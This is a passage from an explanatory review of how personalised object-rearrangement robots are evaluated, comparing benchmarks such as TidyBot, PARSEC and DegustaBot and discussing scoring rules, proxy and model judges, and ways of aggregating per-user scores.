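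Later tests cover only parts of the question. In 2024, Li and colleagues tested a different method on the benchmark using GPT-4V, a model that accepts images as well as text. The model describes what each receptacle is for, based on its surroundings and contents, and then chooses a place for each object. Despite the newer model and more elaborate method, the overall score was 91.4%, only slightly above TidyBot's 90.7% under the same way of averaging. The new method did 3.2 points better when sorting by attribute but one point worse when sorting by subcategory.

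In 2025, Chalamalasetti and colleagues tested freely available models on the second half of TidyBot's method, in which the models had to place objects according to a rule, here written by a human. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B placed 82% of the new objects correctly, and 95% after the researchers trained it on instructions for arranging coloured shapes on a grid. Two Qwen3 models scored zero before and after this training. Since random guesses would have scored about 30%, these two models almost certainly gave answers in a form the scoring program couldn't use, rather than failing to understand where objects go. The experiment shows that some small models can apply a rule reliably, but it didn't test whether they can infer one from an owner's examples.

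A full rerun with a model from 2026 would probably improve on 91.2%, though there isn't much room above that score. The original model's main weakness was poor summaries, and newer models write better ones. The no-preference result is unlikely to come close to 91.2%, because even an excellent model can't tell from common sense alone which of two shelves a person uses for heavy things.

A higher score would still measure performance on preferences that researchers wrote as rules. Ramachandruni and Chernova classify TidyBot's data as rule-based for this reason. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* reports that a version of TidyBot reached a placement accuracy of only 0.44 on arrangements made by real people.

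## What changes when the test uses arrangements made by real people?

The score of 0.44 comes from *PARSEC* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025), a benchmark built on arrangements that follow no written rule. Ramachandruni and Chernova hired people online to put household objects away on a screen. A robot taking the test has to infer each person's preferences from that person's earlier arrangements.

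### Six arrangements from each person

Each of the 72 participants arranged six different sets of objects in one of 15 simulated environments, which gave 432 arrangements. The environments covered five tasks: stocking a kitchen pantry, stocking a fridge, arranging a bathroom cabinet, rearranging a bedroom dresser and decorating a display shelf. Some had identical surfaces stacked in a column, some had them in a grid, and others, such as the fridges, had several types of surface. The objects came from 93 categories. Each set mixed things that suited the environment with random household objects, and participants arranged only the objects they considered relevant.

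To make a test case, the researchers choose one of a person's six arrangements as the answer and give the robot the other five as evidence. They then remove some or all of the objects from the chosen arrangement, and the robot has to put them back. Suppose the chosen fridge contains milk, eggs, lettuce and jam, and the researchers remove the eggs and the jam. The robot's scene context is then the five earlier fridges and the current positions of the milk and lettuce. The earlier fridges may show that this person keeps jam near the milk, while the current one shows which shelf the milk is on.

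One arrangement can produce many cases, because there are 4,095 ways to remove at least one of 12 objects (2¹² − 1). This is how 432 arrangements became a dataset of 110,000 examples. The evaluation used about 3,500 of them, or roughly eight per arrangement. The extra cases make the scores steadier, but all of PARSEC's evidence about how people differ comes from 72 participants, about five in each environment.

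Real people made these arrangements for imaginary homes, as in the survey of 63 adults. Someone paid to arrange six fridges may also take less care than they would in their own kitchen.

### One person, several places

Ramachandruni and Chernova checked whether real people's arrangements differ from the rule-based ones Wu and colleagues used. For one fridge, they compared the arrangements of five participants with those of two artificial users that followed written rules, such as putting soda cans and eggs on the top door shelf and produce on the middle shelf. They used WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, to measure how similar the arrangements were.

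Each real person's arrangements resembled one another less than an artificial user's did. Similarity between people also varied more, with some pairs of participants organising the fridge much more alike than others. The first result is unsurprising, because a program that follows a fixed rule will repeat itself. The test used only one fridge and five people, so the size of the difference could be specific to them.

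One person's fridge arrangements can vary for several reasons. The person may have a flexible preference, such as being equally happy with jam on the upper or the lower shelf. The best place for an item may depend on what else has to fit in. The person may also have been careless, or have changed their mind between the first set and the sixth. PARSEC records where people put things but not why, so it can't separate these explanations.

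In one of the researchers' examples, a user has previously put peanut butter on more than one surface. The robot puts the jar next to the bread because the user tends to keep sandwich ingredients and snacks together. This user has a clear preference about what the jar sits beside, which a list with one shelf for each object would misdescribe.

A person may find many arrangements acceptable (the set S* in the rearrangement task's notation), but each test case contains only one of them. A robot that produces a different acceptable arrangement satisfies the user but still loses points. Hyk and Saisubramanian also accept only one type of receptacle per object, although their artificial user's profile ranks every type.

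This kind of flexibility also limits how high a score can go. Suppose someone keeps mugs on one of two identical shelves and glasses on the other, and doesn't mind which is which. A robot can learn from the earlier arrangements to keep the two apart, but if the cabinet is empty, it has to guess which shelf is for mugs. It will match every placement in the person's last arrangement half the time and none otherwise, so its placement accuracy will average 0.50, even though the person would be content every time. If a single mug were already on the left shelf, the robot wouldn't have to guess. Ramachandruni and Chernova don't report how well the participants could have reproduced their own arrangements, so we don't know how far below 1 the best achievable score is.

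Table settings provide further evidence that real preferences are harder to predict than artificial ones. For *DegustaBot*, Newman, Gupta and colleagues (2024) had 199 people each set five virtual tables, choosing from 125 pictures of plates, cups and cutlery, 25 of each type. GPT-4o picked the exact object a person had chosen 3.7% of the time when it saw none of that person's earlier tables, while guessing among the 25 objects of the right type would score 4%. It scored 9.0% with two earlier tables and 8.9% with four. *DegustaBot* reports much higher scores for artificial users with simple preferences, such as wanting everything red. Some of the misses may not have mattered, since a person who chose one white plate might have been just as happy with another.

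### Right groups on the wrong shelves

PARSEC has three measures, which can rank the same robots in opposite orders. Placement accuracy is calculated here over the removed objects only. *Scene edit distance* (SED) is the smallest number of objects someone would have to move to turn the robot's arrangement into the user's. The *number of incorrectly grouped objects* (IGO) is the smallest number someone would have to move to group the objects as the user did, whichever surfaces the groups are on.

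If each object appears only once, the two distances can be written as follows:

SED = N − Σₛ |Rₛ ∩ Uₛ|

IGO = N − max over π of Σₛ |Rₛ ∩ U_π(s)|

Here N is the number of objects, Rₛ is the set of objects on surface s in the robot's arrangement, Uₛ is the set on that surface in the user's arrangement, and π is a way of pairing the robot's surfaces with the user's. IGO uses the pairing that gives the most overlap, while SED always pairs each surface with itself.

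Suppose a user keeps a mug and a glass on the left shelf of a cupboard, and tea and coffee on the right. Three robots fill the same cupboard from empty:

| | Left shelf | Right shelf | Placement accuracy | SED | IGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Mug, glass | Tea, coffee | | | |
| Robot A | Tea, coffee | Mug, glass | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Robot B | Mug, tea | Glass, coffee | 0.50 | 2 | 2 |
| Robot C | Mug, glass, tea | Coffee | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

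Robot A has the lowest possible placement accuracy, but it is the only robot that groups the objects as the user does. If the shelves are interchangeable, its arrangement is as good as the user's. But if the left shelf is the one a child can reach, the user may want all four objects moved back.

Ramachandruni and Chernova found that people in environments with identical surfaces cared more about which objects went together than about the exact surface, so IGO is probably closer to what users want in those environments. It is less suitable for a fridge, because a robot that swapped the contents of the vegetable drawer with those of the top shelf would have an IGO of 0 despite putting them in the wrong places.

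### How ContextSortLM keeps several valid places

Ramachandruni and Chernova also propose a method, ContextSortLM, that allows for more than one correct place for an object. Like TidyBot, it uses a language model to turn an arrangement into a written rule. It does this for each of the user's five earlier arrangements, then prompts the model again to merge the five rules into one structured record, which can list several valid surfaces for the same objects. If someone kept snacks on the middle shelf in three arrangements and on the bottom-left shelf in two, the record can include both shelves.

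In the last step, the model receives this record, the list of surfaces, the objects already in place and the objects to put away, and writes a command for each new object. The current arrangement helps it choose among the places in the record. If crackers are already on the bottom-left shelf, the crisps can go there too. TidyBot would have had to choose a rule before seeing the shelf.

Alternatives are hard to distinguish from mistakes in the record. Ramachandruni and Chernova report that the method is sensitive to stray placements, such as a coffee mug that ended up in a fridge for no apparent reason. If the record includes the fridge as a valid place for mugs, the method treats a single slip as a preference. In crowded environments, the method also relied too heavily on the record and sometimes put dissimilar objects together.

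### The scores

The researchers compared ContextSortLM with several earlier methods, including APRICOT and ConSOR. APRICOT normally asks the user questions, but in this test it was run without them. ConSOR is a neural network that uses only the objects already in place. The table lists each method's average placement accuracy for new users in familiar types of environment.

| Method | Evidence about the user | Placement accuracy |
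|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | Five earlier arrangements and the objects in place | 0.59 |
| APRICOT without questions | Five earlier arrangements and the objects in place | 0.53 |
| TidyBot variant | One earlier arrangement, chosen at random | 0.44 |
| ConSOR | The objects in place | 0.37 |
| NeatNet | Earlier arrangements | 0.28 |
| Collaborative filtering (Abdo and colleagues) | Earlier arrangements | 0.28 |

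The first three methods used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and had no training on PARSEC. Their scores therefore show what a three-year-old model could do. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* reports 0.61 for a later method, APOLLO, but that study reused the original GPT-4 predictions, so its result doesn't show how much a newer language model would help.

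The six-point difference between ContextSortLM and APRICOT is a fairer estimate of what a better record of preferences contributes than the 15-point gap between ContextSortLM and the TidyBot variant. ContextSortLM and APRICOT had the same evidence, but APRICOT described the user's preferences all at once, in ordinary prose. Their prompts also differed in other ways. The 15-point gap is a poor measure because the TidyBot variant was given one earlier arrangement instead of five and ignored the objects already in place.

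NeatNet had to learn each PARSEC environment from about four people, compared with 67 in its original tests. Ramachandruni and Chernova attribute its low score to this shortage of data, so the score is weak evidence of how NeatNet would do with more users.

The drop from the 91.2% TidyBot scored on its own benchmark has causes other than real people being less predictable than rules. The examples in that benchmark covered every receptacle, while a single PARSEC arrangement may leave some surfaces empty. PARSEC scores also fall when a user doesn't care which of several identical shelves an object goes on, however well the robot has understood the user's preference.

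The language-model methods' scores hint that this indifference matters. ContextSortLM and APRICOT both did best in environments with several types of surface (0.65 and 0.56), even though these typically had more surfaces to choose from. When every surface is the same, people have less reason to be consistent about which one they use. But collaborative filtering and ConSOR scored lowest in the environments with several types of surface, so the surfaces can't be the only explanation.

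When an environment started with zero or four objects, all the methods had lower IGO than SED, which the researchers take to mean that the methods were better at grouping objects than at choosing surfaces. IGO can't exceed SED by definition, so a lower IGO is weak evidence for that claim. The gap does show that some errors were like Robot A's, with the right objects together in the wrong place. The gap closed when the environment started with eight or more objects. Few surfaces were empty by then, so choosing a surface amounted to choosing which objects to put an item with.

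### What 108 strangers accepted

The computed scores don't show whether a difference is harmless or annoying, so Ramachandruni and Chernova also recruited 108 proxy raters. They chose 36 test cases, based on 14 users, in which ContextSortLM, APRICOT, the TidyBot variant and ConSOR all produced different arrangements. Three people judged each case. Each rater first studied the user's earlier arrangements and wrote a summary of them, which the researchers used to filter out careless answers. The rater then saw the objects already in place, the objects to put away and the four results, marked any result that perfectly matched the user's preferences, and ranked all four.

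The table shows each method's placement accuracy, followed by the share of raters who called its arrangement a perfect match.

| Surfaces | ContextSortLM | APRICOT without questions | TidyBot variant | Raters who found no perfect match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, in a column | 0.54; 40.5% | 0.50; 45.2% | 0.46; 21.4% | 16.7% |
| Identical, in a grid | 0.57; 37.8% | 0.50; 43.2% | 0.40; 27.0% | 27.0% |
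| Several types | 0.65; 60.7% | 0.56; 7.1% | 0.46; 25.0% | 3.6% |

ContextSortLM had the highest placement accuracy in all three kinds of environment, but the raters accepted APRICOT's arrangements slightly more often when the surfaces were identical. The percentages are consistent with groups of 42, 37 and 28 raters, so APRICOT's lead amounts to two people in each of the first two groups, which is too few to conclude that it was better.

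The result for mixed surfaces is much harder to attribute to chance. Only two of 28 raters accepted APRICOT's arrangement, compared with seven for the TidyBot variant and 17 for ContextSortLM. Ramachandruni and Chernova write that the two methods with both kinds of evidence beat the others in every category, but APRICOT's result here contradicts that. They suggest elsewhere that APRICOT put too many similar objects together. An average over objects can hide this fault, because a fridge with most things in the right place and one overfilled shelf still scores fairly well. The raters also saw only 36 cases, all chosen because the methods disagreed, while the accuracies cover the whole evaluation, so some of the discrepancy could come from the choice of cases.

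Some raters judged two or more different arrangements perfect for the same user. In the first group, seven of the 42 raters found no perfect match, but the other 35 gave 45 "perfect" marks to the three methods in the table alone. This is direct evidence that people can see several right answers in one person's habits, although the raters were strangers to that person.

The rankings separated the methods even less. Only two pairwise differences were statistically significant: ContextSortLM ranked better than the TidyBot variant on columns of identical surfaces and better than APRICOT on mixed ones. The researchers conclude that people tolerate reasonable variations in placement. But each group had so few raters that the study could easily have missed moderate differences that people cared about.

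The raters were less forgiving about surfaces with a special purpose. They objected to irrelevant objects in a vegetable drawer, on the top shelf of a fridge or on the easily reached bottom shelf of a cabinet. Placement accuracy counts each of these as one error, the same as putting a mug on the left of two identical shelves instead of the right.

### What a stranger can know about someone's wishes

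Between 3.6% and 27.0% of the raters found no arrangement that fully matched the user's preferences. Some of these raters wrote in their summaries that the preferences were unclear, so they may have rejected the arrangements because they couldn't tell what a match would look like, rather than because all four robots had failed.

A stranger can see from five arrangements that someone groups snacks together, but has to guess why. The questionnaire from *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* included the statement "I placed items where most people would expect to find them", which a stranger could judge fairly well from a picture. To judge another statement, "I made sure the items I use most often were easier to grab", the stranger would have to know what the person uses most often. Someone who keeps a blender on the low shelf may make soup every day, or may have a bad shoulder, and a robot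 would need to know which before deciding where to put a heavy casserole dish.

Gosling, Ko and Mannarelli (2002), in *A room with a cue*, had observers judge people's personalities from their offices or bedrooms and compared the results with ratings by the occupants and their peers. The observers tended to agree with one another, and their impressions had some accuracy, but stereotypes about sex and race accounted for part of both the agreement and the accuracy. Three raters who agree about a fridge may likewise be drawing on a shared idea of how people normally keep one. If so, their agreement partly reflects a population norm, even though they were asked about one user.

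This is less of a problem when the question is about tidiness in general. *TidyFlow* (2026) compared a computed tidiness score for tabletop arrangements with the rankings of 47 people, and the two agreed on 73% of pairs. Those people gave their own opinions, so they didn't have to guess what an absent owner wanted.

Medical researchers have studied proxies for much longer, and with higher stakes. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* describes a trial by Barrio-Cantalejo and colleagues, who asked 171 pairs of patients and proxies the same questions about life-sustaining treatment. The proxies predicted 50.3% of the patients' answers with no help, 58.3% when they had the patient's written instructions, and 84.5% after guided discussions with the patient. Arranging shelves is very different from choosing medical treatment, but PARSEC's raters were more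 like the proxies with written instructions, because they had a record of someone's past choices but could not talk to that person.

The owner is a better judge, though not an infallible one. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared outsiders' labels for the emotions in people's posts with the writers' own, and notes that outsiders cannot verify the writers' labels. Outsiders cannot verify a person's rating of their own shelf either, but the rating at least records whether that person is satisfied.

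In *DegustaBot*, participants rated their own table from 0 to 100, then rated a copy in which the objects had been shifted and rotated at random. Newman and colleagues estimate that 72.7% of people would accept a table within the smallest distance tested, but only 19.9% would at ten times that distance. These participants seem much stricter than PARSEC's raters, but that may be because random shifts make a table look crooked, while a mug that a robot puts on the wrong shelf may still look neat. Participants never rated the tables the model arranged, so the estimate of the model's acceptability depends only on distance.

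Ramachandruni and Chernova could have compared strangers' ratings with owners' ratings directly by also showing the four arrangements to the participants whose preferences the robots were trying to match. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) used this kind of design for conversations. Participants rated their own conversations, and outside annotators rated them again as if they were the participants. With both sets of ratings for the same shelves, researchers could count how often a stranger accepts an arrangement that the owner would undo.

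## How can tidying be scored when each household has its own right answer?

Whoever judges an arrangement, researchers need a rule for turning the judgement into a number, and changing the rule can reverse the ranking of two robots. The field has no standard rule. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for robots that adapt to individual users, describes evaluation in this area as fragmented. Some studies measure task success, some ask users, and some calculate a score from a preference function, so their methods are hard to compare.

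### Five scores for four objects

Suppose a robot puts away four objects for Nora, whose kitchen has a cupboard, a counter and a drawer. She prefers her mug and tea in the cupboard but is also happy with them on the counter. Her scissors belong in the drawer. She wants her vitamins on the counter, because she forgets to take them if she can't see them at breakfast. When researchers ask her to arrange the objects herself, she puts each one in the place she likes best for it. The approval figures in the last column are invented.

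| Object | Nora's own arrangement | Also acceptable to her | Robot's choice | Other people who approve of the robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | Cupboard | Counter | Counter | 50% |
| Tea | Cupboard | Counter | Counter | 60% |
| Scissors | Drawer | None | Drawer | 90% |
| Vitamins | Counter | None | Cupboard | 80% |

Five rules give this arrangement five different scores:

- *Exact match* is the share of objects that are where Nora put them. Only the scissors are, so the score is 1/4 = 0.25.
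- *Acceptable places* also gives credit for the mug and the tea: (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75.
- *Rank* gives 1 for a first choice, 1/2 for a second choice and 0 for a place she rejects: (1/2 + 1/2 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.50.
- *Grouping* ignores which receptacle is which. Nora keeps the mug with the tea and the other two objects apart, and so does the robot, so the score is 4/4 = 1.00.
- *Population approval* averages the last column, as Housekeep's soft object success does: (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.70.

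Nora's only complaint is about the vitamins. If she moves them to the counter, where 20% of other people would keep them, she is happy with everything, but two of the scores go down.

| Rule | Robot's arrangement | With the vitamins on the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Acceptable places | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Rank | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Grouping | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Population approval | 0.70 | 0.55 |

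The grouping score falls because the vitamins are now on the counter with the mug and the tea. Population approval falls because most people prefer the cupboard. A developer who used either score as a reward would train the robot to put the vitamins back where Nora forgets them.

The other three rules have limitations too. A robot could put the mug and the tea in the drawer, which Nora rejects, and the vitamins in the cupboard. It would also get 0.25 for exact match, despite making three real mistakes instead of one. A rank score of 0.50 could also come from putting two items in her first-choice places and two in places she can't stand.

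Scoring by acceptable places fails when the objects depend on one another. If Nora is happy to keep her mug and tea in either of two places as long as they are together, she accepts two arrangements. A list of acceptable places for each object allows four, including the two that separate them. Researchers could ask her about whole arrangements, but four objects and three receptacles allow 81 (3⁴), and ten objects and eight receptacles allow more than a billion (8¹⁰). It is more practical to report the scores for acceptable places and grouping side by side and examine the cases where they disagree.

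All five rules also count every object equally. Nora would probably accept a misplaced mug if it meant having her vitamins in sight, but a score could reflect this only if researchers asked her which mistakes matter most.

### Four possible judges

The owner can supply the answer in advance, as in PARSEC, where Ramachandruni and Chernova score robots against an arrangement the robot has not seen. The owner does this once, and researchers can then test any number of robots without asking the owner again. But this method is biased against robots that serve flexible owners, because it accepts only one arrangement when the owner would accept several. Any mistakes the owner made also count as correct answers.

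The owner can judge the result instead, as the test users of Kapelyukh and Johns did, so that a harmless difference no longer counts as an error. But the owner has to return to judge every new robot, which helps explain why that study had only eight judges. Owners also use rating scales differently, so a strict person's 6 may mean the same as a generous person's 8. A quick look also favours arrangements that appear neat. Nora might approve of the clear counter in the evening and notice what was wrong only after missing her vitamins the next morning.

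A proxy rater is easier to recruit, because anyone can do the job, but may guess wrong. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) measured how often outside raters guess correctly, using survey questions that real people had already answered. The raters read a description of a person and chose which of two answers that person had given. The majority vote of three raters was right for 63.3% of 300 questions, where random guessing would score 50%. Proxies may do better at judging shelves, because five earlier examples of someone's fridge are probably a better guide to where they keep jam than a description of a person is to their opinions. No tidying study has compared proxies with owners, so there is no equivalent figure for tidying.

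Proxies also disagree with each other. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of annotators judged which of two conversations a particular user would find more satisfying. They agreed on 47.4% of the comparisons, with a kappa of only 0.19. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), agreement between human raters fell from 94.4% on ordinary prompts to 40.0% on personalised ones. The personalised sample was very small, but the paper's explanation is that raters had to judge on behalf of someone whose preferences they might not share, which also applies to tidying.

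The cheapest judge is a language model given the owner's preference profile. In the test by Dong and colleagues, GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time, almost the same as the human raters. When it rated its certainty at 80 or more out of 100, it was right on 38 of 48 questions (79.2%), compared with 59.2% of the rest. This suggests letting a model judge the high-certainty cases and leaving the rest to the owner, although in this test the owner would still have had to judge 84% of the questions.

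Newer models still have this problem. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge whether a chatbot's personalised answer was better than a generic one. All five rated the personalised answers higher than human annotators did. The annotators considered 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than the generic version. The best model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.37 with the human ratings, where 1 would mean the same ranking.

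That correlation is low partly because the three annotators, who were not the users, agreed only weakly with one another (a correlation of 0.325). More worryingly, several models inflated their ratings of answers that explicitly mentioned something about the user, even when this didn't improve the answer. A model that judges tidying might similarly reward a robot for following the wording of a profile, for example by putting everything blue on one shelf, whether or not the owner likes the result. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the person concerned should ideally be the judge.

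A model judge's high agreement rate with human annotators doesn't show that it knows what a person wants if that person wasn't asked. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a model judge agreed with the majority of human annotators in 90.14% of cases. The nine annotators were computer science students reading other people's profiles. The result is good evidence that the model can replace such annotators, but the profile's owner might disagree with all of them.

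Model judges may also be bad at recognising when someone has no preference. The two models in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* rated 0.6% and 7.4% of pairs as ties, while human annotators did so in 22% of their ratings. An owner may not care which of two shelves holds the mugs, so a tie can be the correct verdict in tidying. A judge that nearly always picks a winner would make a flexible preference look firm.

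### How far can a fork move?

Newman and colleagues looked for a compromise in DegustaBot by using people's ratings of their own tables and of randomly disturbed copies, so nobody had to rate the predictions. The task took 20 minutes and paid $4, so paying the 199 participants for all 995 tables and their ratings cost about $800.

By comparing the two ratings, the researchers estimated how many people would tolerate a given amount of movement. They counted a person as accepting the copy if the rating dropped by less than 0.2, which presumably means 20 points on the 100-point scale. Subtracting one rating from the other also reduces the effect of strict and generous raters. The researchers then had GPT-4o predict a table and measured how far its objects were from where the person had put them, using the *root mean squared deviation* (RMSD):

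RMSD = min over R, g of √[(1/N) Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − R(bᵢ − g)‖²]

Here aᵢ is the position of object i on the person's table, bᵢ is its position on the predicted table, and N is the number of objects. A program first slides the whole predicted arrangement by g and rotates it by R to fit the real one as closely as possible. The RMSD is the typical remaining distance between matching objects. If the RMSD uses the same scale as the model's predicted positions, a value of 0.10 is about a tenth of the picture's width.

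| RMSD threshold | People likely to accept the table | Predicted tables within the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 72.7% | 14.5% |
| 0.05 | 33.3% | 33.2% |
| 0.10 | 19.9% | 53.2% |

Newman and colleagues conclude that the model produces acceptable tables between 14.5% and 53.2% of the time. The upper figure is generous, because it includes tables at a distance that about four in five people would reject. A rough average acceptance rate is more informative. It is about 21–30%, assuming that each acceptance rate applies to the tables between its threshold and the previous one, and that between 0% and 19.9% of people would accept the remaining 46.8% of tables.

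Even this estimate covers only the layout. RMSD doesn't change if the model chooses a red plastic plate instead of a white china one, and the model chose the exact object only about 9% of the time. RMSD also stays the same if the whole setting shifts, so a perfect layout moved to one corner of the table would get 0, the best possible score. A study could measure both problems by showing people the predicted tables, but this would require a second session with each participant.

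### Half rating, half formula

*In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, August 2025) presents a benchmark that combines human judgement with a calculation. It draws on 15 activities from BEHAVIOR-1K, including tidying, cleaning, packing and loading, and has 22 scenarios with 1,596 objects in total. The researchers wrote a default preference for each type of activity. For example, when tidying a table, everything should lie flat instead of being stacked.

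Participants look at an image of the final scene and rate from 0 to 10 how well it fits the stated preference. A program separately scores features of the scene, with weights that depend on the preference. The overall score is the average of the human rating H and the calculated score F, where x is the weighted total of the features:

Score = (H + F) / 2, where F = 10 × (x − lowest x) / (highest x − lowest x)

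A person's rating and a formula's score can correct each other. The formula can check for overlapping objects more consistently than a person can, and the person can notice problems the formula doesn't cover. But averaging the two hides any disagreement. A scene that a person rates 10 and the formula scores 4 averages 7, the same as a scene that gets 7 from both, even though the person or the formula has probably missed something in the first scene.

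Another problem is that the scaling makes F depend on the other scenes in the comparison. If three robots have feature totals of 6, 8 and 9, their F scores are 0, 6.7 and 10. If the researchers leave out the worst robot, the middle one's score drops from 6.7 to 0, although its feature total is still 8. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both use the same lowest and highest values.

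Li and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on tidying tables of five to ten objects, with and without the part of the prompt that lets it learn preferences from a person's corrections. They measured how closely the inferred preference matched the stated one, where 1 is a perfect match, and how well the model applied the preference in new scenes, apparently out of 100.

| Objects | Inferred preference, with and without learning | Application, with and without learning |
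|---|---|---|
| Boxes and cylinders | 0.95; 0.47 | 85.5; 66.7 |
| Everyday objects | 0.86; 0.39 | 93.3; 89.0 |

With everyday objects, the model understood the preference much less well when it couldn't learn, but its application score fell by only about four points. The preference was to avoid stacking identical objects. A robot could easily satisfy this without knowing about it, so a high score on such a task is weak evidence of personalisation. The boxes and cylinders were a better test because whether to mix them or keep them apart depended on the number of each.

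The raters had an easier job than PARSEC's raters because they could read the preference instead of inferring it from earlier arrangements. Their ratings are therefore a more reliable check on whether the robot followed an instruction. But the preferences came from the designers, so no owner could object that a written preference left something out. The paper also doesn't report the number of raters.

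### What a personalised score should be compared with

A placement accuracy of 0.70 is hard to judge without knowing what a robot could achieve without knowing the owner. The first comparison to make is with the same method given no preferences. TidyBot's 91.2% accuracy with preferences is impressive because its accuracy without them was 45.6%. Kapelyukh and Johns ran this comparison by replacing the user vector in NeatNet with zeros, which stand for a neutral preference. The average rating for tidying a known scene fell from 8.8 to 3.6. DegustaBot's RMSD was 0.174 with no earlier tables, 0.116 with two and 0.108 with four, so most of the improvement came from the first two.

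Even a large gain over the no-preference version may come partly or wholly from general information, because anyone's examples can show a robot what the receptacles are for and how full a shelf should be. To measure how much of the gain is personal, researchers can give the robot a different user's examples and score the result against the original user's wishes. If accuracy is 0.45 with no examples, 0.60 with a different user's and 0.70 with the user's own, only 0.10 of the 0.25 gain depends on knowing that user.

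NeatNet's test on new scenes came close to this design. Putting every object at its average position scored 2.2 out of 10, copying the arrangement of a random training user scored 5.9, and NeatNet scored 9.7. Copying a random user therefore achieved about half of NeatNet's lead over the average position. Part of that was luck, because the random user often sorted the coloured shapes the same way as the test user. A stricter test would have put the random user's vector into NeatNet instead of copying their arrangement directly.

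The third comparison is with the owner's own arrangement on another day. If Nora arranges the same objects twice and puts her mug in different places, no robot can match both arrangements. In *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, Jasberg and Sizov (2017) study the same problem in recommender systems, where people's ratings vary even when their tastes stay the same. The "magic barrier" is the point beyond which measured accuracy can't improve because of this variation.

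For placements, the barrier is easy to estimate. Suppose Nora puts her mug in the cupboard 80% of the time and on the counter 20% of the time, at random. Two of her arrangements agree about the mug with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A robot that always chooses the cupboard is right with probability 0.80, so it can match Nora more often than she matches herself. In general, if an owner repeats a share a of her placements, the highest accuracy a robot can expect is somewhere between a and √a:

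a ≤ best possible accuracy ≤ √a

This assumes that the two occasions are independent and that nothing in the room reveals which place she will choose this time. The best accuracy on PARSEC is 0.59, and how close that is to the limit depends on how often people would repeat their own placements in the same situation. If they would repeat only 40%, the limit is at most 0.63 and the method has almost reached it. If they would repeat 90%, the limit is at least 0.90 and the method could still improve a lot.

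None of the studies in the table below measured this directly.

| Study | No preferences | Another user's preferences | Owner on a second occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (TidyBot) | Yes | No | No, the users are artificial |
| Kapelyukh and Johns (NeatNet) | Yes | Partly, by copying a stranger's arrangement | Partly, owners rated their own earlier arrangement |
| Newman and colleagues (DegustaBot) | Yes | No | Partly, owners rated their own table straight after setting it |
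| Ramachandruni and Chernova (PARSEC) | No | No | No, each person's six sets of objects differed |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | No | No, the designers wrote the preferences |

NeatNet's users rated their own earlier arrangements 8.5 out of 10 on average, so even a perfect copy of what someone did may not score 10. This helps interpret NeatNet's score of 8.8, but it measures satisfaction, not whether people would put the objects in the same places again. The two arrangements of each room in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* don't reliably show that either, because the existing layout in one of the tasks may have influenced participants. Researchers could measure it with little extra work by asking some participants to return a week later and arrange the same objects from scratch.

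### Ten users and one average

Once each user has a score, researchers usually publish the mean. Suppose two robots each serve ten people, with these placement accuracies:

| | Users' scores, lowest first | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Mean of the two lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 0.20, 0.20, then 0.95 for the other eight | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Robot B | 0.70, 0.75, 0.75, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.85, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.73 |

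The means are identical, but Robot A is better for eight people and almost useless for the other two, who would have to move four out of every five objects themselves. Robot A looks clearly better by the median, which doesn't reflect how low the lowest scores are. Only the last two columns show the problem, and the mean of the lowest scores shows it most directly.

Which robot is better depends on its purpose. A company that lets dissatisfied customers return the product might reasonably choose Robot A. A housing provider that installs the same robot in every flat should prefer Robot B, since its residents can't choose a different robot.

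Kapelyukh and Johns report means and standard deviations, but these don't show the lowest score. NeatNet's average score for one of the abstract scenes was 8.25, with a standard deviation of 1.45. If all eight test users rated that scene, one of them could have scored it as low as 4.4 (8.25 − 1.45 × √7). With so few users, the researchers could have listed every score.

DegustaBot's acceptance rates have a similar limitation. A 20% acceptance rate for tables at a certain distance could mean that the same tolerant people accept every such table or that everyone accepts one in five. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their use of consensus labels and average ratings, and recommend methods that preserve disagreement instead of treating it as noise.

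Pooling all users' objects into one score can hide a badly served user who has few objects. Suppose nine users have 20 test objects each and a robot places 90% of them correctly, while a tenth user has five objects and the robot places one correctly. Pooling the objects gives 163/185, or 0.88. Averaging each user's accuracy gives 0.83, because the tenth user then counts as much as anyone else. Wu and colleagues similarly average over scenarios when they evaluate TidyBot.

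Low scores can also be bad luck. If a robot has an 80% chance of placing any object correctly for any user, and each user has four test objects, a given user has about a 3% chance of getting at most one correct placement. Among ten users, there is a 24% chance that this happens to at least one, even though the robot is equally accurate for all of them. Researchers can find out who is consistently served badly by testing each user on several occasions, using half of the results to pick out the lowest scorers, and reporting how those users scored in the other half. If the two lowest users of Robot A score 0.20 again, the robot is bad at predicting where they want things, but if they rise to about 0.80, their first scores were due to chance.

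## What happens when a detector judges one person by the average household?

Scoring by a household's own standard requires information about that household, but the detector on a working robot often has only an instruction and some images. If it has learned where most people keep things, it will apply that norm in every home.

### The better robot gets the lower score

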